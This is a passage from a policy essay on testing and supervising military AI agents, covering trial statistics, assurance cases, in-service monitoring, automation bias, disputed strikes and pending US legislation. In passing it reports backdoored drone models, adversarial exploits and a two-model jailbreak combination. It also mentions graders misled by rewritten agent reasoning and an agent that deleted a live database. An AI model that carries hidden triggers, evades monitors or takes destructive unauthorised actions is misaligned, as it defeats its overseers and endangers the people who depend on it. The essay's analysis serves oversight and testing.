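Updates need similar care, since a corrupted version can reach all 1,000 drones in one night. The army could install each version on 100 drones first and wait before updating the rest. This would catch a model that can no longer recognise tanks on grass, but not a backdoor whose trigger the enemy is saving for a later battle. To limit that danger, the army would have to keep some drones on a model trained on none of the same data as the update, even if that model normally performs slightly worse.

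## Whether testing can keep up with systems that change

An army that updates 100 of its 1,000 drones first is running a test, and what it learns depends on how closely those first missions resemble later ones. Suppose the 100 drones fly over dry fields in June with version 12 of a recognition model, and testers count the tanks they find. The army then knows how well version 12 finds tanks in those conditions, but not how version 13 will do in November or how often either version mistakes a bus for a tank.

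A test result supports a claim about a weapon in service only if the tested version, conditions and measures match those in actual use. If a radar stays the same for ten years, testers can confirm this match once and rely on it for a long time. Under the 30-day rule for new frontier models, they would have to confirm it again every month. Agentic systems can also change between updates.

### Claim, evidence and argument

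An assurance case sets out the reasoning from a test to a decision to field. Take a naval task group whose software combines radar, sonar, aircraft and allied reports into one map of nearby ships. Its assurance case might read:

- Claim: in coastal waters, the map will show any ship that comes within 30 miles in less than two minutes, at least 99 times out of 100.
- Evidence: in exercises, 300 ships approached the group, and the map showed every one in time.
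- Argument: those approaches resemble the ones the group will meet at sea, because testers used the same software version and sensors, sailed through ordinary fishing traffic, and told some crews to hide.

A critic can attack the claim, the evidence and the argument separately. The claim is at fault if two minutes is too slow against a missile boat, and the evidence is at fault if the testers miscounted. Even if both are sound, the argument fails if all 300 captains wanted the navy to see them.

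Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that agentic systems mainly weaken the argument that test results predict behaviour in service. A programme can then complete every required test and still have little reason to expect the system to behave the same way once deployed.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

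The number of trials depends on how rare a failure has to be. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence need enough trials that a system with the unacceptable failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect record:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of one in 1,000, this gives 2,995 trials. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. So n is about 3/p, and rearranging this gives the 3/n rule for trials with no failures.

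| Claim: the system fails less than once in | Clean trials needed | Trials a year with a new model every month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 29 | 348 |
| 100 | 299 | 3,588 |
| 1,000 | 2,995 | 35,940 |
| 10,000 | 29,956 | 359,472 |

The navy's 300 approaches were therefore just enough to support its claim of 99 in 100. A claim of 999 in 1,000 would require about ten times as many trials, 2,995 if none fail and roughly 4,700 if one does.

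Good models will often fail such a test. A model with a true failure rate of one in 10,000, ten times better than the claim requires, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. If each monthly model is that good, the chance that all twelve pass is about 3%. Testers should write a rule for handling failures before they start, because programme staff under pressure will be tempted to call a failure a fluke.

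Whether 36,000 trials a year is a lot depends on what a trial involves. If each is a ten-minute simulation and testers have 100 computers, they can finish a month's 2,995 trials in five hours. If each is a one-hour exercise with a real staff, the same number would take four months of running day and night, and the model would be out of date by the end. Simulation makes this many trials manageable, but testers must then rely more on the argument that the simulated sea resembles the real one.

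Someone also has to grade the results, and the Pentagon has cut its independent test office by about half. A second language model can grade them quickly, but that model needs testing too. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions, which raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90%. They would use such graders to explore and sort results, not to certify a system.

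### Why the trials are rarely independent

The calculation fails if the trials resemble each other too closely. Testers might reach 3,000 trials by running 30 scenarios 100 times each. If each scenario always gives the same result, the repeats add nothing, and the testers effectively have 30 trials. A perfect record then supports a failure rate below about one in ten, not one in 1,000. In most real test programmes, repeats add some information, but it is hard to know how much.

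Agents make this worse. Each step depends on the previous one, so an early difference can alter everything that follows. An agent with a memory may also carry something from one trial into the next, unless testers wipe the memory each time. But then they are testing an agent with no experience, while the one in service may have been accumulating information for weeks.

The assumption fails completely against an opponent, because he chooses the conditions. Imagine that the navy's map fails to show a boat in only one situation in 10,000, when it sails close behind a large trawler and switches off its radio beacon at a certain moment. Testers who pick situations at random have a 74% chance of missing this flaw in 2,995 trials. An enemy who discovers it will use it for every boat, so the failure rate could rise from one in 10,000 in the test to nearly 100% in the attack. The attackers that beat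 the Go program KataGo exploited its weakness in the same way.

Hiring a red team to search for failures, as DARPA is doing, is better than running more random trials. But if the team finds nothing in six weeks, that shows only that any weaknesses are hard for that team to find in that time, and no formula can convert this into a failure rate. A buyer can still compare two systems by how long the same team takes to defeat each one.

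### What established tests take for granted

To find out how well current methods suit agents, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents on testing military AI and autonomous systems, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO. They extracted 240 testing practices, counting a practice only if the document explained what testers examine, at what stage, and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. They examined what each method assumes about the system under test and found eight assumptions, in four groups, all of which agents weaken.

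| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | It puts together new sequences of actions to reach its goal |
| Specifiability | They know what inputs the system will receive | It selects its own sources during a task |
| Specifiability | They know which tools and databases it connects to | Its connections can grow after approval |
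| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | Small differences build up over many steps |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes while the version number stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Parts that work separately will behave similarly together | Agents send each other free text that nobody specified in advance |
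| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the authority and time to stop it | It works quickly, adapts, and delegates tasks to other agents |

In one of the review's five invented scenarios, an agent maintains a naval map like the one above. The agent chooses which ships and aircraft to ask for information based on where it finds gaps in the map, so it is partly responsible for judging whether its own map is complete. This also makes test results harder to interpret. If the map is worse in storms, the cause might be the weather itself or the agent's choice of different sources.

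The agent also keeps its memory when one watch of officers relieves another. On Monday it may infer that a vessel is a harmless fishing boat, and by Thursday a new officer may see "fishing boat" on the map with no sign that the label is an unchecked inference. The software version has not changed, so the usual rules do not require a new test. The navy could freeze the memory to keep the system as it was tested, but it would lose the continuity between watches that made the agent worth buying.

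In a second scenario, an agent recommends how to distribute units across a theatre of war. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between two rear areas. It also proposes moving another unit one hour before the main attack begins. That unit is screening the attack, so moving it would leave the attackers exposed. Testers using a conventional method might put both proposals in the class "move one unit" and test a single example. If they test the maintenance unit's move, they learn nothing about the dangerous one. They can define narrower classes, but they cannot list every combination of units, timing and enemy activity that an agent might produce.

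Testing parts separately has similar limits. One agent may write a sound supply plan and another a sound attack plan, but the plans may assume different dates. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment involved deliberate misuse of two models rather than a command system, but it still shows that the safety of each part is weak evidence that the whole is safe.

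The review has important limits. Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses by comparing what agents do with what the methods assume, not by running experiments. Classified programmes may already have better methods, and testers often know things that never reach a published manual. The review therefore gives good reason to doubt that the published methods justify confidence in agents, but it does not show that any particular agent performs badly. It also does not assess whether anyone can prove that human supervision works, because that would take experiments with operators.

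### Agent Network

The Pentagon is already building a system of this kind, called Agent Network. It launched the project on 25 June 2026, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds". The Chief Digital and AI Office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The contractors include Palantir, which supplies the Maven targeting platform, and Lumbra, a newer company that makes software for coordinating agents.

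The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, and says Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. That limit matters for safety, but testing is still not easy, because an agent that shows a commander three options has already discarded others, and testers have to examine both. The announcement came two weeks before the deadline for the pace-setting projects' first demonstrations, but it mentions no demonstration, and no test results appear to be public.

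The agents are also difficult to test because no single set of trials could represent everything that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office wants them to help with, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The department could test each task separately, but it has not announced how it will divide them.

Militaries may also build more agents than their staff can check. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes a defence intelligence security official who welcomed the chance for staff to "build their own agents". The official, who does not work directly on Agent Network, acknowledged that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. If 500 offices each build one agent, and each agent needs only 299 clean trials, the department must run about 150,000 trials before any agent is updated.

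Experts disagree about how capable such agents are. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that language models cannot reliably do tasks above a certain complexity, because they perform a limited number of operations for each piece of text they produce. This limit matters less for an agent that can write more text or pass a calculation to ordinary software. Illia Pashkov, who founded the firm SINT Labs, told Defense One that agents had done weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also described a company whose agent deleted a live database. Both accounts suggest that agents should be tested on problems as large and complex as a real campaign, since success on small ones may not carry over.

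### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues think that nobody can currently support a broad claim about an agent, such as "this system is safe for command and control", but that testers could support narrower claims as methods mature.

Testers can narrow their claims about a system by limiting its mission. Testers of self-driving cars specify the roads, weather and speeds for which they approve a car, then test it across that range. Military testers might approve an agent only to propose fuel deliveries for one brigade, using four listed databases. They could sample that range fairly well. The comparison with cars is imperfect, because an enemy will try to push the agent outside its approved conditions.

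Another approach is to test the whole sequence of steps, not just the final answer. An agent might produce a good delivery plan after reading a file it had no permission to open, or after a mistaken search that happened to do no harm. A test that checks only the plan would miss these errors. Testers can record each action and check the record against rules such as "confirm that the bridge is open before choosing the route". They can apply the same rule to different plans and models, which saves work when the model changes.

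Engineers can also enforce certain rules with a checker outside the agent. The checker might block any order that moves a unit during an attack unless the operations officer has approved it. This suits a small number of dangerous actions, because it is much harder to write a commander's intent as a rule than to write a permission as one.

Finally, testers can measure how much an agent's choices vary under identical conditions. They might run one planning task 50 times with the same model, tools and starting memory, and find that the agent chooses the northern route 45 times and the southern route five times. If it later chooses the southern route 25 times out of 50, chance alone is extremely unlikely to explain the difference. Without the first measurement, testers couldn't tell a real change from ordinary variation. Richard and colleagues cite research which found that the reported effects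 of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

Even if all these claims are true, an agent's plan may still be a bad one. Many of the methods come from recent papers, and nobody has validated them in military command.

### What it costs to keep evidence current

Some evidence about a system can come only from using it, so Richard and colleagues want the decision to field it to become a continuing one. Their proposal gives advocates of early fielding part of what they want, but adds duties that last as long as the system is in service.

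A bounded mission makes an agent less useful. The fuel agent cannot help when the brigade runs short of ammunition, and staff will press to extend it during the shortage, when nobody has time to test the extension.

Staged fielding takes time. An agent can first run alongside a staff that ignores its advice, then advise one headquarters, and then several. A headquarters that handles 20 suitable cases a day needs five months to collect 2,995, and by then five newer models may have arrived. Ten headquarters could collect the same number in 15 days, but their cases would share the same weather, enemy and phase of the war, so they would provide less evidence.

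Monitoring in service needs people who investigate what the monitors find. One method keeps a frozen copy of the approved agent and gives it a sample of the reports that the working agent receives. If the two begin to differ by more than their usual variation, the working agent's memory is a likely cause. Someone then has to decide which is right, since the working agent may have learned something true. Monitors that continually update their baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline, because the baseline shifts with it. Monitoring may also become harder in general, since Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for the UK AI Security Institute that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

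Correcting an agent can also take a lot of work. If the agent has stored a false report that a bridge is down, deleting the report may not remove three plans based on it or a summary the agent sent to another agent. Engineers need a record of where each item came from and what the agent derived from it, but Richard and colleagues find that developers seldom keep one.

Approvals that expire would stop militaries from relying on old evidence indefinitely to justify a system. The navy might approve its map for 90 days, for one fleet, with one model and a fixed list of sources. The approval would lapse sooner if anyone changed the model or added a source, or if monitoring found a large enough change in behaviour. A named officer would answer for the risks the tests had not resolved. There appears to be no public example of a military that approves agents this way.

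An approval could run out in the middle of a battle, so a commander would need the power to extend it, perhaps for 14 days and in writing. But ten extensions in a row would in effect make the approval permanent, so someone outside the chain of command should see how often this happens. It is also unclear how large a change should end an approval, which Richard and colleagues regard as one of the main unsolved problems. If the threshold is too low, the navy will repeatedly lose the use of a good map because of harmless variation, and if it is too high, the map can deteriorate for weeks while still approved.

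Retesting after every update is easier to organise than one might expect from the figure of 36,000 trials, if the tests are short. A force can keep the old model in service while it tests the new one. If testing takes 20 days, soldiers receive each model 20 days late but always use a tested one, and the force can still meet a 30-day deadline. If testing takes 90 days, the force misses the deadline every time and needs three teams testing in parallel to avoid skipping models. The supplier must also keep the old version available, so the contract should require this. This approach works for announced updates, but it doesn't address an agent whose memory has changed its behaviour since the last test.

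### How medical regulators handle software that changes

Regulators of medical devices face a milder version of the same problem. A company that sells software for finding possible tumours in lung scans may want to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners. Under the older approach, a significant change could require a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency now also accepts a "predetermined change control plan", one of the civilian models that Richard and colleagues suggest adapting.

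In such a plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one, and assesses the risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it agrees, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as they pass the tests in the plan. For the lung software, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version finds at least as many tumours as the old one in a fixed set of scans. The plan would not cover using the software to diagnose heart disease.

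An army could write a similar plan for a drone's recognition model. The plan might let engineers retrain the model on pictures of known vehicles in new weather, provided the model still finds tanks on grass and does not mistake more buses for tanks than before. Officials would debate the pass marks once, in peacetime, instead of every month under pressure. Retraining on a new kind of target would still need a full review. Directive 3000.09 already distinguishes substantial changes from smaller ones, so such a plan could make its rule more precise.

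The medical system has advantages an army lacks. Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy, while a military staff may never learn whether a rejected option would have worked. Tumours do not change their appearance to deceive a scanner. The FDA is independent of the companies whose devices it reviews, but the Pentagon approves systems it wants to use itself.

A new frontier model is also a much larger change than the ones such plans usually cover. Its developer has replaced the weights, and may have changed the training data and methods, without telling the buyer exactly how. That would be hard to list in advance as an expected change with known risks. A force that uses frontier models could preapprove changes to the databases and permissions around the model, but run a full set of tests on each new model. For Agent Network, the Pentagon would first have to decide which tasks those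 tests cover.

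## Whether people can supervise machines at operational speed

Testing never finds every error in a learned model, so armed forces count on people to catch the rest. Users of targeting aids often point out that an officer approves each strike. That approval prevents a mistake only if the officer can recognize it and has the time and authority to stop the strike.

Armed forces relied on this kind of supervision long before machine learning. One of the best-documented failures involved a missile system whose software followed rules written by engineers.

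### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air-defence missile system. Its computer tracks flying objects by radar and classifies them by features such as speed, height and path. It can then launch a missile by itself or wait for an operator's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles but also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

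On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border mistook a returning British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had lost power. The battery's crew approved the launch. Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the Army had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm. The classification rules were also too broad because they included anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. If the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the computer would have reclassified it.

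Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the second case in *Army of None* (2018). By then, crews were keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution. On 2 April a radar showed what looked like a ballistic missile, and a headquarters ordered a battery to bring its launchers to readiness. Nobody ordered the battery to fire, but its computer was in automatic mode and launched as soon as the launchers were ready. It shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. The standby setting gave people control over firing, but the officers who lifted it did not realise that doing so would let the computer fire.

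The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign. If the computer misidentified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of the reported missiles would be friendly aircraft, and a crew that had practised only against real attacks would not expect that.

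The board recommended better identification of friendly aircraft, a shared picture of the airspace and more operator control over major actions. Later software distinguished more finely between aircraft and missiles. Training was harder to change. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automation increases the number of expert operators needed. He wrote that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

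People can also misread correct information from a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Telling crews to distrust their equipment would not have prevented that error.

### What experiments show about automation bias

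Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They asked 80 students to watch instruments in a simple flight simulation. Half had an automated aid that usually alerted them when something needed a response. When the aid missed an event, its users noticed it 59% of the time, while students without an aid noticed the same events 97% of the time.

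Planners therefore cannot estimate the safety of a person and a machine together by multiplying their separate error rates. Suppose an aid misses 5% of events. If its users stayed as alert as people without one, they would overlook 3% of the events it missed, and only 0.15% of all events would go unnoticed. At the alertness measured in the experiment, they would overlook 41% of the events it missed, or 2.05% of all events, nearly 14 times as many. If the aid missed more than about 7.3% of events, the two together would do worse than a person alone. These figures assume that users respond to every alert they receive.

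In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias, or excessive trust in the system, appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make soldiers too trusting, though the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

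In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants pictures marked as enemies or allies, then asked them to decide from memory whether to fire a drone's missile at one of them. A robot responded to their first answers with random advice. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in another. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but their final answers were right only about half the time.

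Professionals are also vulnerable to bad advice from newer systems. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with sound advice. The doctors could ignore the advice, but the course evidently did not teach them when to do so.

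None of these participants worked in military targeting. Targeting staff know their subject better than students do and take the consequences more seriously, but they are also more tired and under more pressure. The Patriot crews were trained soldiers, and at least one of them trusted a wrong label.

Better procedures can reduce overreliance on machine advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an experiment with 199 people, found that making users think before they saw or accepted advice, for example by asking for their own answer first, reduced overreliance more than giving them an explanation with the advice. People tended to like the most effective designs least, so a staff that chooses its own software may reject the features that best prevent overreliance.

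### The time to review a thousand targets

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 put supervision under much greater pressure, because Central Command's staff used Claude and Maven to generate roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If a team spends 20 minutes checking each target, the work takes

1,000 × 20 ÷ 60 = 333 hours

Fourteen teams working around the clock could finish it in a day. With eight-hour shifts, the force would need 42 teams, or 126 people if each team had three members. A single team would have 86 seconds for each target.

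A military that can strike 1,000 targets could plausibly find 126 reviewers, though experienced image analysts and lawyers are scarce. But forces often buy targeting software to employ fewer people. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that a US Army corps using Maven in exercises needed only about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to strike or reject. If 20 people divide that work, each has 72 seconds per decision. The corps could add all 126 reviewers and still have less than a tenth of the old staff.

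The time staff spent on each target in Iran does not appear to be public. Many targets probably came from lists that analysts had compiled and checked years earlier, so a target that received only a short final review may still have been examined before. Even a twenty-minute review may be poor. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the department had used a lot of AI decision support to plan strikes in Iran. In conventional planning, people with different expertise check each other's work. If software does most of that work, one small team at the end has to replace all those checks and may be unable to find out why the software selected a target.

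### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026 an American missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Intercept (2026) reported that it killed at least 175 people, most of them children, and that a preliminary US military investigation attributed the strike to a "targeting error". The school stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. According to The New York Times (2026), the building had once been part of the base, and Central Command officers had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

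No published finding attributes the error to AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The Minab base was a fixed target, probably on a list that Central Command had built up over decades. Military lawyers examine that list, and other reviewers would have looked at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Experts told Semafor that the military would have removed the building if anyone had identified it as a school. Evidently no reviewer identified it, and several reviews add little protection if they all rely on the same old file.

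The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a later CNN report, from July, in which three sources said officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The Pentagon's target-development platform contained the alerts, but officials bypassed them for "expediency". If this is true, the failure was the reverse of automation bias, because the software gave a correct warning and people overrode it.

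AI may still have contributed indirectly, because when software can prepare 1,000 targets in a day, anyone who stops to check an old one holds up the operation. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened at Minab. The accounts rest largely on anonymous officials, and no final report appears to be public. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded from the preliminary findings that the United States had not taken all feasible precautions, which the law requires whether or not a model chose the target.

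Congress heard critics of AI targeting on 16 September at the hearing on human approval that Oliverio covered. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. None represented the Pentagon or a company that supplies targeting software. The hearing therefore covered the case against current practice but not the evidence needed to test it, such as how long reviews take and how many recommendations officers reject.

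### Disputed reviews in Gaza

The most detailed allegations about hurried review concern Israel. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published the journalist Yuval Abraham's interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, and sources said the main check was to confirm that the target was a man. They said the army had accepted the system after a manual review of several hundred names found that about 90% were correct.

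The Israeli army rejected this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants and that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and army directives.

The two accounts conflict on what Lavender does, but less directly on how people used it, because officers under pressure can skip an independent examination that a directive requires. The interviews come from a few anonymous people and cannot establish how often officers skipped it, and the army's statement describes only what analysts must do. Records showing when each analyst opened and approved a file could settle much of the dispute, but Israel has not published any.

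If the reported 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. An officer who approved 50 names in a row would have a 99.5% chance of approving at least one wrong name, if errors were independent. Confirming that a target is male would catch very few of these errors. Spending 20 minutes on each name would have taken the 14 teams in the earlier calculation about 37 days. That is a long time in a war, though the army could have started with the most dangerous suspects.

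### Is a human veto a disadvantage?

Some advocates of military AI think armed forces should stop relying on human approval. Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control* covers a British conference where Keith Dear of the technology company Fujitsu compared war with stock trading, in which computers already act faster than people can. He argued that as warfare speeds up, insisting on a person in the loop will become "a choice to lose". He would test an AI system on the legal rules for attacks, just as an army tests a soldier, and hand over a decision once the system performs better than people. He argued that it would then be unethical to refuse.

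Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, replied that controlling these systems conflicts with their purpose, because armies buy them to take people out of the process. She also warned that people are more inclined to trust a machine when they have little time to overrule it.

Dear's argument is strong for missile defence, where waiting for a person to decide may mean losing a ship. It is much weaker when the target is a fixed building, because the reviewers at Minab had at least a day. His proposed test also needs an agreed answer to each case, and people often disagree about whether an attack was proportionate. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, and they can cancel some mistaken trades. An army can build similar automatic halts, but it cannot cancel a strike after the missile has landed.

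### Doctrine for the people who approve strikes

Doctrine could match the review of each target to the time available. A ship's captain who expects a missile attack can authorise automatic fire in advance, against missiles only, and keep a switch to stop it. A suspected rocket launcher on a lorry may allow a few minutes, enough for a trained officer to study live video. For a building, a force can require a recent image, a second analyst and a lawyer. The force should also specify who may declare a target urgent, because staff who have fallen behind will be tempted to give buildings only the brief review meant for lorries.

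A minimum review time only works if the workload is also limited. If each target needs 20 minutes, one team can review three an hour. When the queue grows, the commander must add teams or strike fewer targets, unless a named senior officer agrees in writing to a shorter review. Teams could still wait out the 20 minutes without checking anything, so they should also record their own judgement before they see the software's.

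The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the Pentagon to identify the person responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force by such systems. For five years, operators would also have to verify each target with a second source or with data that did not come exclusively from AI. This would guard against nonexistent targets generated by a model, but it might not have saved the school at Minab, because the outdated intelligence file did not come from AI and could have counted as the confirming source. A stricter rule would require evidence that is both recent and independent of the original file.

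Forces can also measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, a rate that planners now mostly assume. Airport scanners test their operators by inserting images of weapons into scans of real luggage. In an exercise, instructors could plant 100 wrong targets among several thousand and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 60, their true detection rate probably lies between 50% and 70%. The force could repeat the test with a higher workload or a new model.

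Reviewers also need practice without AI, or they will lose the knowledge that lets them recognise a bad recommendation. Airlines have faced this problem, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged them to give pilots more practice flying by hand. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate's 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects essential combat skills. That assessment could show which skills are fading, but it would not provide training.

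The most developed proposal for reporting mistakes is in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, as a subcommittee drafted it in May 2026. The proposal would cover actual harm and near misses that could have caused significant harm. One official would collect the reports and decide whether each needs a local response, a change to one programme or action across the department. In the most serious cases, the department would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before continuing to use the system. The proposal would also protect soldiers, civilian staff and contractors from retaliation if they report a problem in good faith.

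That protection covers reporting, but not refusing. Suppose an analyst rejects a recommended strike on a lorry because the image is poor, and the lorry turns out to carry rockets that kill three soldiers. Everyone will know about the refusal, whereas if the analyst accepts the recommendation and the strike kills a farmer, the mistake may never be discovered. Analysts who care about their careers therefore have a reason to accept. A force can reduce this pressure by protecting anyone who records an honest reason for refusing, while letting a senior officer overrule the refusal and sign for that decision. Requiring a similar signature when someone bypasses a warning would at least identify who decided that an old file was good enough.

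### Human judgement in the 2027 defence bill

Directive 3000.09 does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", and in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to give the phrase more content. Its draft would keep the phrase and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to:

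- let human operators supervise them;
- include ways to intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- give controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of how they selected targets, including the data and logic.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the draft would ban lethal force without appropriate human judgement, the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons, and its use to monitor or target individuals in the United States.

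These requirements could be weaker than they look. The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but it also includes substantial portions of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Kelly's bill requires such features only to the "maximum extent practicable", and supervision, intervention and manual control only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that supervision is not appropriate for a drone designed without a radio link. Some flexibility is necessary, since no one can steer every missile by hand, but this wording would allow a design choice to justify the absence of control.

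The five listed features also describe the machine and not the work of the person using it, and none of them limits how many decisions one officer may make. A targeting platform could have a stop button, a clear display and perfect records while its users approved a target every 72 seconds. In Small Wars Journal (2026), Tsotniashvili called the Senate provision a step forward but wanted more specific rules, so that oversight is "meaningful rather than ceremonial".

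The House subcommittee's draft is more explicit about software but leaves the details to the Pentagon. It would require new policy on systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including software that develops targets or matches weapons to them. That would close the gap in Directive 3000.09 that leaves most targeting aids unreviewed. Clark called it a "big change".

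| | Senate committee draft, June 2026 | House subcommittee draft, May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main approach | Sets standards in law | Orders the Pentagon to update its policy within a year |
| Stopping a system | Intervention or termination, and a manual fail-safe | "Realistic and combat-effective" rules for intervention and override |
| Records | Target-selection data and logic | "Appropriate" rules for auditability and traceability |
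| Incidents | A central repository that includes near misses | A reporting programme with protection against retaliation |

The House draft would also let existing programmes continue while the Pentagon writes the new rules. A separate section would write Hegseth's deadline into law as a goal, with new models reaching the department's shared AI platforms within 30 days of public release. That section keeps existing testing requirements in force but adds no testers. The Senate draft has a similar weakness. It would make the director of operational test and evaluation responsible for checking that systems work against adapting enemies, but this year the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

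The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text but did not describe its AI provisions in the announcement. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers published versions that day and had not settled all their differences. The bill was not yet law, so the Pentagon could still decide for itself how much human judgement is appropriate.

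## Whether a force can change course once it has committed

A force that decides its reviewers need 20 minutes for each target may be unable to return to that pace. If 20 people now do work that once took 2,000, the force would have to hire and train replacements for the staff it no longer has. It may also need its supplier's help to change the software. The case for fielding AI early depends on such reversals being practical.

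### How dependence builds up

Dependence usually grows through a series of sensible decisions. Suppose a headquarters buys a planning tool for one office. Staff load their maps, unit lists and supply records into it, and the tool stores them in the supplier's own format. The format may include an ontology, which defines what counts as a unit, a depot or a target and how they relate to each other. The raw records are fairly easy to copy into another product, but the links between them are much harder to rebuild, especially if only the supplier has documented them.

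Users then write small programs that rely on the tool to produce the morning report or warn of a fuel shortage, and all of these stop working if the headquarters stops using it. After two years the headquarters switches off its old system to avoid paying for both, and the clerks who knew it move to other jobs. Eventually planners rely on the tool's speed. If it prepares an attack order in one hour instead of twelve, the commander may schedule attacks closer together. A slower replacement would then disrupt the plan even if it made fewer mistakes.

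All of this can happen with an honest supplier, and it gives the supplier bargaining power. If leaving would cost the headquarters $50 million, the supplier can raise its charges by nearly that much in total before leaving becomes cheaper.

### The F-35's missing data

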